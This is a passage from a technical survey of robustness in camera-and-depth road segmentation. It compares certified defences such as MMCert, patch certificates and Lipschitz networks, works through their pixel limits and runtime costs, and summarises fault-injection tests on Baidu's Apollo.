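The map ignores every pixel with a reliability below 0.3, so these pixels neither mark obstacles nor clear space. The robot is not allowed to drive through unknown cells. Pixels above the threshold count in proportion to their reliability. If more than 40% of the image is unreliable, the robot's speed limit drops from 0.5 m/s to 0.15 m/s.

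Tsai compared this system with an ordinary map and with other ways of handling bad depth, all under severe glare. "False obstacles" is the share of cells marked occupied that were actually free, and "missed obstacles" is the share of occupied cells that the map marked free.

| Method | False obstacles | Missed obstacles | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 43.2% | 1.2% | 28 of 98 |
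| Strict stereo confidence filter | 8.5% | 0.8% | 49 of 89 |
| Depth completion (HDCNet) | 9.2% | 6.5% | 66 of 81 |
| Reliability map | 5.6% | 1.8% | 96 of 105 |

Collisions fell from 14 in 98 runs with the ordinary map to 1 in 105 with the reliability map. HDCNet, which fills in missing depth with a neural network, produced fairly few false obstacles but missed more than three times as many real ones as the reliability map. The strict filter missed the fewest obstacles but left so much space unknown that the robot often failed to reach its goal. Without glare, both the ordinary map and the reliability map succeeded in every run.

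The threshold needs careful tuning, because the success rate was 91% at 0.3 but only 80% at 0.2 and 82% at 0.4. When Tsai left glass walls and doors out of the training data, false obstacles rose only from 5.6% to 7.2%, so the reliability network still worked on at least one unfamiliar material.

The rule prevents rejected depth from creating new free space, but cells that were free before the glare began stay free while the system rejects new measurements. A person who steps into one of those cells could therefore go unnoticed. Tsai's tests used fixed reflective surfaces and repeated 10-metre runs, so they would not reveal this problem. On a road, where other vehicles move quickly, free cells would need to become unknown again after a short time. The slower driving mode may also explain part of the drop in collisions, since the ordinary map had no such mode.

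All these results come from one indoor robot with one type of depth camera, not from road segmentation. An equivalent for road masks would be a third label, "unknown", besides road and non-road. USNet already computes a suitable signal, the conflict, which is 0.72 in the second worked case while the uncertainty is only 0.07. Labelling high-conflict pixels as unknown would prevent the more confident sensor's output from determining the label alone, but it would also cause more false alarms.

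## What can be proved about a road segmentation network under attack?

A failed attack proves little about a network's robustness, because a better attack may exist. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit can alter a prediction. For road segmentation from colour and depth, the only published certificate appears to be MMCert, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and tested with SNE-RoadSeg on KITTI Road.

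The guarantee covers a voting system that runs a retrained copy of SNE-RoadSeg 100 times on each frame, with most of both images hidden each time, and not the network as Fan and colleagues published it.

### What the attacker may change

The attacker knows the network completely and may simultaneously change up to $r_1$ pixels of the colour image and up to $r_2$ pixels of the depth image. These pixels can be anywhere in the image and change by any amount. A pixel counts once, even if all three of its colour values change.

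Most of the attacks described earlier fall outside this threat model, because they shift nearly every value by a few steps and so change far more pixels than MMCert allows. MMCert's limit covers turning ten black pixels white but not brightening the whole image by a single step.

### Voting on almost empty images

A KITTI image has 375 × 1,242, or 465,750, pixels. For each frame, MMCert works as follows:

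1. Choose $k_1$ = 9,000 colour pixels and $k_2$ = 1,000 depth pixels at random, and hide all the others.
2. Run the network on what is left to get a complete road mask.
3. Repeat both steps with new random choices until there are 100 masks.
4. Give each pixel the label that it received most often.

Each sample contains 1.9% of the colour image and 0.2% of the depth image. Hiding the rest protects the network, because a changed pixel can only affect the samples that include it. A network trained on complete images does badly on such sparse ones, so Wang and colleagues retrained SNE-RoadSeg with at least 95% of each image hidden.

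Changing one depth pixel alters several surface normals, so the guarantee for raw depth holds only if the system hides depth pixels before computing the normals. But when each sample keeps 1,000 pixels scattered across the image, only about two places per sample still have both their left and right neighbours. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the normal estimator handles these gaps. They also don't report how well the voting system does with colour alone, so it is unclear how much the depth image contributes.

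### How far an attack can move the vote

Let $\rho$ be the chance that a random sample avoids every changed pixel. With $n$ pixels in each image,

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{n-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n}{k_1}} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n}{k_2}}.$$

Now imagine drawing the same pixel positions from the clean frame and the attacked one. In a share $\rho$ of all possible draws, the two samples are identical, so the network gives identical masks. Votes can differ only in the remaining $1-\rho$. In the worst case, all of those votes switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner's share $p_A$ then falls by $1-\rho$ and the runner-up's share $p_B$ rises by the same amount, so the attack cannot change the label if

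$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-\rho).$$

For example, if the attacker changes ten pixels in each image, $\rho$ is 0.805 and the gap must be at least 0.39. Road segmentation has only two labels, so the winning label needs at least about 69.5% of the vote.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the bound with this simple argument for classifying single images. Wang and colleagues use a more general argument that also covers attackers who add or delete elements, such as video frames. For changed pixels, their condition reduces to the one above, apart from rounding terms that are negligible with this many possible samples.

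The argument also works in reverse, which matters because a car never receives the clean version of an attacked frame. If the car certifies a label on the frame it receives, the clean frame would have had the same label, as long as the two frames differ in no more than the permitted number of pixels. An attacker may still be able to make the vote too close for the car to certify the label.

### What 100 votes can prove

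Nobody can run the network on every possible sample, so the true vote shares are unknown. MMCert estimates them from 100 samples using Clopper-Pearson bounds, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a count. Even if all 100 votes are for road, the true share could be as low as 93.3%, because a share that low would still produce a unanimous vote about once in a thousand times ($0.933^{100} \approx 0.001$). With a permitted error of 0.1%, 93.3% is therefore the highest share that can be proved for a single label from 100 votes.

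A mask has 465,750 labels, so an error rate of 0.1% per label could produce more than 400 false certificates in every frame. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) address this with a method that abstains on uncertain pixels and certifies the rest, correcting for the number of tests. They point out that treating the whole mask as one prediction fails if even one pixel has an unstable label.

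MMCert uses the same correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method. For each pixel $j$, it calculates $\alpha_j^*$, the smallest permitted error at which the pixel's votes still meet the condition. It then sorts these values from smallest to largest and compares them with a rising series of thresholds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{n},\quad \frac{\alpha}{n-1},\quad \frac{\alpha}{n-2},\quad \dots$$

The method stops at the first value above its threshold, certifies the pixels before that point, and abstains on the rest. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, the chance of any false certificate in a frame is at most 0.1%. A car that processes ten frames per second could still average one such frame every 100 seconds.

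The correction makes the test very strict. The threshold starts at about two in a billion, and MMCert halves it because it has to bound the shares of both labels. At that threshold, even 100 unanimous votes prove only that the label's true share is at least 81.3%. To be certified, a label needs about 80 of the 100 votes even if the attacker changes nothing, and about 95 if the attacker changes ten pixels in each image.

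The condition also protects only the true vote shares, as Levine and Feizi note for their own method, whereas a car would count 100 new votes on the attacked frame. Near the limit, the correct label's true share could drop to just over 50%, and a count of 100 votes would then often favour the wrong label. Levine and Feizi handle this with a separate test that abstains when the vote is too close. MMCert picks the label with the most sampled votes, so a car using it would need such a test as well.

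### Certified scores

To score a whole mask, MMCert assumes the worst about every pixel without a certificate. Let $TP$ be the number of road pixels that have the correct label and a certificate, and $TN$ the same for non-road pixels. All other pixels count as errors. With $N$ pixels in total,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{N}, \qquad \text{F-score} = \frac{2TP}{N + TP - TN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{N-TN}.$$

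The earlier mask of 1,000 pixels has 360 correct road pixels and 570 correct non-road pixels. Suppose that 340 of those road pixels and 550 of those non-road pixels have certificates.

| Measure | Without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| F-score | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| IoU, road | 83.7% | 75.6% |

Except for a small chance that a certificate is false, no attack within the limit can push the true vote's scores below the certified values. The real worst case may be milder, since one attack might not be able to change all the uncertified pixels at once.

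Like the ordinary scores, the certified ones treat both kinds of error alike. The same certificates could provide a more useful measure, the share of non-road pixels that no permitted attack can make the network label as road. In the example, that share is 550 of 600, or 91.7%. Wang and colleagues do not report this measure.

Their scores are also not comparable with those on the KITTI leaderboard, because they trained on 231 of the labelled images, tested on the other 58, and scored the masks in the camera's view rather than from above.

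### How many changed pixels?

The condition limits how many changed pixels any network can be certified against. The largest possible gap between the two vote shares is 1, when every sample gives the same label, so $\rho$ must be at least one half. Each changed colour pixel has a 1.9% chance of appearing in a sample, and each changed depth pixel a 0.2% chance. With 31 changed pixels in each image, $\rho$ is still above one half, but with 32 it falls to 0.49997 and the certificate fails.

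The table gives the largest number of changed pixels that MMCert can certify at these settings if every vote is unanimous.

| Samples per frame | Same number in each image | Depth only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 174 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 303 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 31 | 322 | 35 |

Wang and colleagues used 100 samples, so the first row applies to their experiment. Using 1,000 would nearly double the limit for changes to both images, but using more than that would barely raise it.

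At the limit, a frame loses all its certified pixels at once. All pixels with unanimous votes have the same $\alpha_j^*$, so if one fails the first comparison, they all do. Fischer and colleagues saw a similar effect on Cityscapes with a different kind of certificate. As they demanded a larger guarantee, certified accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed, because they had too few samples to prove anything about even the most stable pixels.

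The published KITTI plots run from 0 to 25 changed colour pixels, which fits a limit of this size. MMCert's printed formula for the runner-up's upper bound doesn't work when the runner-up gets no votes. In that case, the standard Clopper-Pearson bound for 100 samples is 18.7%, which gives a limit of 17. Treating the bound as zero would raise the limit to 24, but 100 samples can't prove that the runner-up's share is zero.

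Wang and colleagues also tested MMCert on recognising emotions from video and sound, and these results provide a firmer check of the condition. With eight video frames and eight audio frames changed, MMCert guaranteed the correct label for more than 40% of test clips, while randomized ablation, the older method, guaranteed none. The condition predicts this failure, because randomized ablation would have needed a gap of 0.92 between the vote shares and 100 unanimous votes can prove a gap of only 0.83. With ten frames changed in each input, MMCert also guaranteed none, as the condition predicts.

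### MMCert against randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi designed randomized ablation for a single image. To compare it with MMCert, Wang and colleagues put the pixels of both KITTI images into one list and drew 10,000 from it, which gives about 5,000 from each image. They chose this total so that both methods would be about equally accurate without an attack.

They report that MMCert did better for every combination of $r_1$ and $r_2$ they tested. The limits for 100 unanimous votes explain much of this:

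| Attack | MMCert (9,000 colour, 1,000 depth) | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in both | 17 colour + 17 depth | 17 colour + 17 depth |
| Four depth pixels per colour pixel | 13 colour + 52 depth | 6 colour + 24 depth |
| Depth only | 174 | 34 |
| Colour only | 19 | 34 |

MMCert has a large advantage when the attacker changes mostly depth, because its samples contain very little depth data. For an attack on colour alone, the same settings give a lower limit than randomized ablation does.

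Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of $k_1$ to $k_2$ while keeping the total at 10,000. When the attacker changed equal numbers of pixels in both images, ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1 gave similar results. When the attacker changed more depth pixels, 9:1 did best, and its lead grew as the attack became more uneven. This pattern follows from the condition alone. For equal numbers, the limit is 17 pixels in each image at all three ratios. For four depth pixels per colour pixel, the limit is 6 colour pixels at 1:1, 9 at 3:1 and 13 at 9:1.

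They advise sampling less from the sensor that the attacker can change more easily, as long as accuracy doesn't suffer. In the extreme case, the system samples no depth at all, which makes it immune to every depth attack because it uses only the camera.

The advice also requires knowing in advance whether an attacker will change more colour or depth pixels. For attacks that change more colour than depth, Wang and colleagues switched to 4,000 colour and 6,000 depth pixels, and MMCert again did better than randomized ablation. But a car's designers have to choose one setting before any attack. If they chose 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels and the attacker changed four colour pixels for every depth pixel, the limit would be 16 colour and 4 depth pixels, compared with 24 and 6 for randomized ablation.

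The limits do not explain why MMCert also did better for equal numbers of changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that MMCert is more stable because each sample contains a fixed number of pixels from each image, while under randomized ablation the numbers vary. This explanation is convincing for the emotion task, where randomized ablation keeps an average of only four video frames per sample, and often as few as two or as many as six. On KITTI, the number of colour pixels is typically within about 50 of 5,000, and a 1% variation should hardly matter. The two networks also trained on differently drawn samples, which may matter more.

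### The cost in accuracy

Hiding most of the input makes the network less accurate when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues plot their KITTI scores without listing the values, but Levine and Feizi give figures for image classification. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they kept 1,000 of each image's 50,176 pixels, or 2%, nearly the same share as MMCert keeps of the colour image. Accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network of the same type. For half of the test images, the label was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if an attacker changed any 16 pixels, or more in some images.

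On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they measured the trade-off in more detail:

| Pixels kept, of 784 | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

Each sample must contain enough pixels that the network's errors don't keep the votes from agreeing, but few enough that a changed pixel doesn't appear in too many samples.

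Sub-sampling probably harms the road class less than most others, because a large, uniform surface remains recognisable from scattered pixels. It works poorly where a label depends on a few specific details. In tests reported in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it certified none of 100 pairs whose image and text were harmful only in combination.

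Small obstacles on the road could cause the same problem. With the focal length used earlier, a box 20 centimetres wide and high covers about 52 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. On average, a sample contains one of its colour pixels, and 36% of samples contain none. Only about one sample in ten includes a depth pixel from the box. The network would have to label the box mostly from the surrounding road pixels, so the vote could well label it as road. If enough votes agreed, MMCert would certify that label, because a certificate guarantees only that an attack can't change the label. An error of 52 pixels would also barely affect the certified F-score.

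### Does the limit match real attacks?

The certificate holds against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented, whereas the defences in the earlier sections have been tested only against particular faults and attacks. The proof treats the network as a black box, so engineers could apply the same method to RoadFormer or any other fusion network after retraining it on sparse images.

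The certified limit is cautious. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could certify the median image against 8 changed pixels, but the attack they tried needed 31. That attack did not use the network's internal weights, and a stronger one might need fewer pixels. The true limit for the median image is therefore between 8 and 31.

Even if the true limits on KITTI were several times higher than those MMCert can certify, most physical attacks would still exceed them. A manhole cover 60 centimetres across and 10 metres ahead takes up about 240 pixels of the colour image, but MMCert can certify at most 35. A laser that removes a 20-degree sector of the LiDAR data can affect about 250 columns of the depth image, or up to 94,000 pixels. That is nearly 300 times the depth limit of 322, and losing a sensor changes its whole image.

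Including fewer depth pixels in each sample would raise the limit, but not by enough. To certify a change of 94,000 depth pixels, even with unlimited samples and unanimous votes, each sample could include only three depth pixels, so the network would work almost entirely from colour.

The guarantee best fits a fault or attack that damages only a few pixels, such as a defect at a few points on the camera's sensor. An attacker who has broken into the car's data stream could also change just 17 pixels, but would have no obvious reason to change so few.

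The guarantee also requires the vote to run while the car is driving, which takes far too long on ordinary hardware. Fischer and colleagues measured about half a second for one run of their segmentation network on a full-size Cityscapes image, and 93 seconds for a certified mask from 100 samples. The statistical calculations took about 30 of those seconds, using code not optimised for speed. SNE-RoadSeg ran at 4.5 frames per second in the speed comparison with USNet described earlier, so 100 runs would take about 22 seconds, in which a car moving at 10 m/s would travel 220 metres. USNet would need 2.3 seconds, in which the car would travel 23 metres. Running several processors in parallel could shorten the delay, but the car would still have to do about 100 times as much computing for each frame.

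## Which other robustness proofs could apply?

Most physical attacks change far more pixels than MMCert can certify. Other certificates limit properties such as the area of a patch, the movement of an object or the total size of a change, rather than the number of changed pixels. Nobody appears to have applied any of them to road segmentation from colour and depth, so each would need adapting.

### Changes inside one patch

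A patch certificate covers an attacker who can change everything inside one region of limited size and nothing outside it. Because the changed pixels lie together, a single mask can hide them all. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such certificate for segmentation, called demasked smoothing. It hides part of a colour image, fills the gap using a second network, segments the result, and repeats this with other masks.

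The recovery version is meant to keep the label unchanged. It divides the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch and uses five masks, each showing every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five results. If all five agree on a pixel's label, at least three will still agree after an attack, and the majority vote stays the same.

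The detection version guarantees only that an attack is detected. It compares the mask predicted from the full image with masks predicted from copies of the image, each with a different band hidden. The bands overlap so that one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is, and the patch can't affect the prediction from that copy. So if all the predictions agreed on the clean image, a patch that changes a label in the full-image mask makes it differ from the mask for that copy, which triggers an alert.

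The table shows results for whole-scene segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes. "Large classes", such as road and sky, are those that fill much of the image.

| Version | Largest patch | mIoU without attack | Pixels certified and correct | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.5% of image | 24.9% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 13.0% |
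| Detection | 1% of image | 53.1% | 63.6% | 57.3% | 32.6% |

Recovery more than halves the mIoU, because each run receives only a fifth of the real image. Detection leaves the original mask unchanged, but it raises false alerts for 20% of correctly labelled pixels. Recovery took about 2.2 seconds per image on five graphics processors.

On a KITTI image, 0.5% is about 2,300 pixels, ten times the size of the manhole cover at 10 metres. But the manhole attack worked only from about 2.2 metres away, where the cover would fill some 22,000 pixels, nearly 5% of an image of that size. Yatsura and colleagues report that detection still works well for patches of 5%. They tested recovery only up to 2%, and it got steadily worse as the patches grew.

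For a road segmentation network, each mask would have to hide the same area in the colour and depth images, since one object can corrupt both. If the car computes depth from its camera, it would have to mask the colour image first and then compute depth separately for each mask, because the manhole patch distorted depth well beyond its own edges. Filling in the masked areas could also erase a small obstacle.

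Column masks might be more useful against attacks on depth alone. They hide the full height of the image, so the proof also covers a full-height strip, such as the 250 columns that a laser can erase by removing a 20-degree sector of LiDAR data. If four extra runs each hid a different band of 500 depth columns, at least one would completely hide any such strip. The colour image would stay visible, so nothing would need filling in, but the network would have to be trained on partly missing depth. At USNet's speed, all five runs would take about 0.11 seconds. Masking would have to come before any interpolation, which would otherwise spread false depth into neighbouring columns. There appears to be no published test of this idea.

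Newer patch certificates are no closer to covering road segmentation. *MRCert* (2026) covers image classification and a single square region. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) handles irregular shapes, such as a triangle of sunlight on a stop sign, but it aims to verify the result for only 90% of the possible patch contents. An attack could still succeed using the other 10%.

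### Changes in the scene

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the RoadFormer+ group) certifies camera-LiDAR object detection against geometric changes. In its tests, a car ahead either rotates by up to 30 degrees in each direction or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Both sensors record the changed scene correctly, so the certificate covers difficult scenes, not false data.

For rotation, the method works as follows:

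1. Divide the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees, 600 in all.
2. At each step, run the detector 1,000 times with random Gaussian noise added to the image and the LiDAR points.
3. Take a low percentile of the 1,000 confidence scores.
4. Use the lowest of these percentiles over all steps as the guaranteed confidence.

The percentile has to be low enough to cover the angles between steps. Let $M_x$ and $M_p$ be the largest possible changes to the image and the LiDAR points between any angle and its nearest step, and let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ be the noise levels. Because the final detector reports the median confidence, the required percentile is $\Phi(-s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

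$$s^2 = \left(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2.$$

If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, $s$ is 0.5 and the method uses the 31st percentile. A similar calculation gives limits for each coordinate of the predicted box, and those limits determine the smallest possible overlap with the real car.

The table shows certified results for 62 simulated scenes per test. "Found" means confidence stays above 80%, and "located" means the box's IoU stays above 50%.

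| Detector | Input | Found, ±30° | Located, ±30° | Found, 10–15 m | Located, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. CLOCs's results support this for location, but the camera-only MonoCon has a higher certified detection rate than CLOCs under rotation, and a higher rate than FocalsConv when the distance changes. SECOND's zeros for "found" are partly due to the 80% threshold. Within 10 degrees of rotation, the certificate guaranteed an accurate box in every scene, but SECOND's confidence was too low to count as "found".

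The proof also assumes that, within a very small range of angles, no two images differ by more than the images at the ends of the range. This assumption was checked only by experiment.

For road segmentation, this approach seems best suited to calibration errors. Rotating the LiDAR relative to the camera by up to one degree changes the depth image but not the correct mask, because the mask is defined in the camera's view. Engineers would need to generate the depth image for any angle, certify a road probability for each pixel instead of one box, and correct for the number of pixels. At USNet's speed, 600,000 runs would take almost four hours per scene. KITTI images also have 84 times as many pixels as the 64-by-87 images in these tests, so the same rotation would change them more and probably require finer steps. Most of this work happens before the car is on the road, but the car would still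 need to compute a median over many noisy runs for each frame.

Another approach uses data to define which changes the proof covers. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and adds noise only in the directions in which those images vary. On face segmentation, this certified 84% of pixels at a noise level where ordinary smoothing certified 27%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the new method covers far fewer directions of change. An attacker can also choose a direction it doesn't cover. The method might suit changes in light or weather, but KITTI Road has only 289 training images, fewer than the method uses for a single input.

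### A limit built into the network

Smoothing needs many runs per image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, need only one, because they build the limit into the network. A network $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If an attacker changes the image by at most $\varepsilon$, the outputs therefore move by at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose a pixel's output for road is higher than its output for non-road by a margin $m$. The cheapest way to reverse them is to move each by $m/2$, a total change of $m/\sqrt{2}$, so the label is safe if

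$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The limit on output change applies to the whole mask. If changing any single pixel's label takes an attack of size 0.05, an attack of size 0.1 can change at most four labels, because the squares of the sizes needed for each label add up and $4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.1^2$. MMCert has no shared limit like this, so its certified score must count every uncertified pixel as wrong.

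On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues compared their network with the smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues for attacks of size 0.1:

| Method | Runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
| Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |

Smoothing needs about 600 times as much time as the Lipschitz network to match or beat it. For attacks of size 0.17, smoothing with 120 runs certified 84.8%, compared with 77.3% for the Lipschitz network.

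An attack of size 0.1 is tiny, though. With colour values between 0 and 1, it can change 650 values by one brightness step (1/255) each, or every value by about a seventieth of a step. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.7, which is far outside this limit but well within MMCert's.

The same method can also bound one type of error separately. In a test on finding polyps in medical images, it guaranteed that an attack of size 0.1 could make the network miss at most 61% of polyp pixels. That guarantee is weak, but a similar bound on the share of obstacle pixels that an attack could make the network label as road would be very useful.

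Standard attention layers are not Lipschitz, so RoadFormer could not use this method without a redesign. SNE-RoadSeg consists mainly of convolutions, which engineers could constrain and retrain, but its conversion of depth to surface normals is a problem. In the earlier example at 20 metres, a change of one depth step out of 255 turned a normal from vertical to horizontal. The conversion magnified that change about 360 times, so a limit of 0.1 on changes to the normals would shrink to about 0.0003 on changes to the depth image. Using several neighbouring pixels would reduce this factor, and a convolutional network that takes raw depth would avoid the problem.

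If the outputs change by at most $L_c$ times any colour change and $L_d$ times any depth change, a label survives a joint attack of sizes $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_d$ as long as

$$L_c\,\varepsilon_c + L_d\,\varepsilon_d < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

*SAGG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a robustness certificate for networks that classify videos from images and sound, using the Lipschitz constants of their separate encoders.

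### Why separate certificates don't combine

The joint condition shows the danger of certifying each input separately. If $L_c$ and $L_d$ are both 1 and the right side is 1, a colour change of 0.9 or a depth change of 0.9 is safe alone, but the two together may change the label. Similarly, MMCert can certify 19 changed colour pixels or 174 changed depth pixels, but not both at once.

Delattre and colleagues prove that smoothing certificates do not combine in general either. Such a certificate relies on one measured number, the share of noisy copies of the input that get the winning label. The proof must therefore hold for the most fragile network with that share. This network gives the winning label to exactly the copies that the attack makes rarest compared with before. The proof finds them by dividing each copy's probability after the attack by its probability before it and taking the copies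 with the lowest ratios first.

Their counterexample has two inputs. The first can take only two values, $a$ and $b$, and the second is a continuous number with Gaussian noise. Suppose the attack makes $a$ half as likely and $b$ twice as likely. The noise on the two inputs is independent, so their ratios multiply. If the most fragile network gives the winning label wherever the combined ratio is at most 1, it accepts a ratio of up to 2 on the second input when the first is $a$, but only up to 0.5 when the first is $b$. Two separate certificates would each apply a single fixed cut-off, so they can't describe this network. Two changes that each stay within their own limit can therefore break the joint one. (The printed example uses ratios of 1 and a large number, which can't both hold because probabilities add up to one, but the argument works with the values used here.)

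Their own method, hybrid randomized smoothing, calculates a joint limit on certified changes to an input with discrete parts, such as words, and an input with continuous values, such as an image. They tested it on a filter that classifies text-image pairs as safe or unsafe. When the attacker could also add one token (a word or part of a word), the average certified image change fell only from 3.99 to 3.76. Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on a fast graphics processor.

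These limits are large partly because the filter labels a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. With a noise level of 1, a pair that looks unsafe in half of its copies gets a limit of 3.9 under this rule, compared with 0 under a majority vote. A similar rule for roads would label a pixel as blocked if even a tiny fraction of noisy copies did. This would protect obstacle labels well but would probably also label much of the open road as blocked.

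If colour and depth both change by small continuous amounts, adding Gaussian noise to both already gives a joint limit, as in COMMIT. The hybrid method would be more useful when an attacker completely replaces a few depth pixels and slightly changes the whole colour image. It would first have to be extended to handle a whole mask instead of one label per input.

### Is road a better case for sub-sampling?

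MMCert-style sub-sampling certified none of the 100 text-image pairs, which were harmful only when the text and image were combined. When Delattre and colleagues kept a random half of the words and image patches, the average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12%. When they kept 5%, it fell to 2%. Keeping the whole image and a fifth of the text did not help, nor did keeping all the text and a fifth of the image.

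They must have used a stricter threshold here than the 0.0046% in their own method, since an average of 12% is far above that. But a fairer threshold would probably not have helped much. If each sample keeps half of the words, changing one word can affect half of the votes, which is far more than the average share of 12%.

Delattre and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse evidence and expect sub-sampling to work best when the evidence is redundant. Evidence for open road is redundant because the road covers a large area, thousands of pixels show much the same surface, and both sensors record it. In the Cityscapes tests described earlier, networks with only colour or only depth reached nearly the same road IoU. MMCert's results on KITTI Road also show that sub-sampling can certify road labels.

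Sub-sampling is less suitable where only one sensor can tell two surfaces apart, as with a level lawn or a pothole. MMCert keeps few depth pixels, which removes much of the evidence for the pothole. Sub-sampling is therefore likely to certify the middle of the road most easily, and to have the most difficulty with road edges, potholes and small obstacles.

### Sensor failures without a certificate

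*SARFusion* (2026) lists missing cameras, misalignment and timing errors among the conditions that can severely degrade 3D object detectors. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports losses of 5 to 16 points in camera-LiDAR segmentation from sensor failures and calibration drift. These are experimental results, and no published certificate appears to cover such failures for segmentation from colour and depth.

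Total sensor loss is the simplest case if the lost input becomes a blank image. Only one change is then possible, so the car can run the network once more with blank depth to find which labels stay the same. This check covers only the current frame and does not show whether those labels are correct.

If an attacker controls the whole depth image, no certificate can help much. A certified label would have to stay the same for every possible depth image, so depth could not have influenced it. The 80-degree laser attack comes close to this case. For a narrower attack, the column masks described above could in principle guarantee only that the system would raise an alert.

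Even short timing errors exceed the existing limits. In the earlier example, a depth image that is 0.1 seconds old places a car 10 metres ahead 1.5 metres too far away. The car covers about 14,000 pixels, far more than MMCert's limit of 322 for depth. If depths of up to 80 metres are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the change has a size of about 2.2, more than 20 times the 0.1 used in the Lipschitz tests. COMMIT's approach fits better because a delay is a single number that engineers could divide into small steps. They would need a simulator that produces the depth image for any delay, and the guarantee would cover only the scenes they simulated.

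## How are perception systems tested and approved for the road?

In the car industry, "certification" usually means declaring that a vehicle meets the legal requirements for sale. In Europe an authority does this by approving a vehicle type, while in the United States the manufacturer declares compliance itself. A robustness certificate like MMCert's is different and doesn't show that a vehicle meets these requirements, since it can be valid even for a pixel that the network labels wrongly. An authority can also approve a car whose networks have no robustness certificates.

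Safety depends on what the car does, so engineers also need tests of the complete driving system.

### Injecting faults into a complete driving system

A planner may cope with a bad frame, or it may turn a brief error into a crash. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore damaged the sensor data of Baidu's Apollo and recorded how the car drove. Apollo detects objects with cameras and LiDAR, so the results are not about road segmentation from colour and depth, but the test method would carry over. For each of 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults, it works like this:

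1. Generate 100 traffic scenarios and run Apollo through them in a simulator with working sensors.
2. Drop every scenario in which Apollo already fails.
3. Inject the fault and run the same scenario again.
4. Keep adjusting the fault's settings, favouring those that bring the car closer to a collision or push it further from its original path.

A run fails if the car hits something, obstructs another road user, speeds, runs a red light or does not reach its destination. Because the undamaged car passed the same scenario, the fault very probably caused the failure. A scenario counts as failed under a fault only if more than five of the fault's settings lead to failure. The table shows the counts for half of the faults, averaged over ten repetitions.

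| Camera fault | Failures | LiDAR fault | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Camera rotated | 0.6 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Lens partly covered | 25.8 | Signals from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | LiDAR rotated | 95.0 |

The mildest LiDAR fault caused more failures than the worst camera fault. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses LiDAR distances directly to avoid obstacles. A rotated LiDAR puts those obstacles in the wrong place, while intact LiDAR data can largely make up for a rotated camera.

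That is plausible, but the counts also depend on how severe each simulated fault can get. Tian and colleagues repeated some tests with fault models from an earlier benchmark. The benchmark's model of sensor misalignment caused 52.5 failures, compared with 95.9 for theirs, and its model of excessive brightness caused 9.6, compared with 28.1. The counts are also not accident rates, because the method searches for the most harmful settings.

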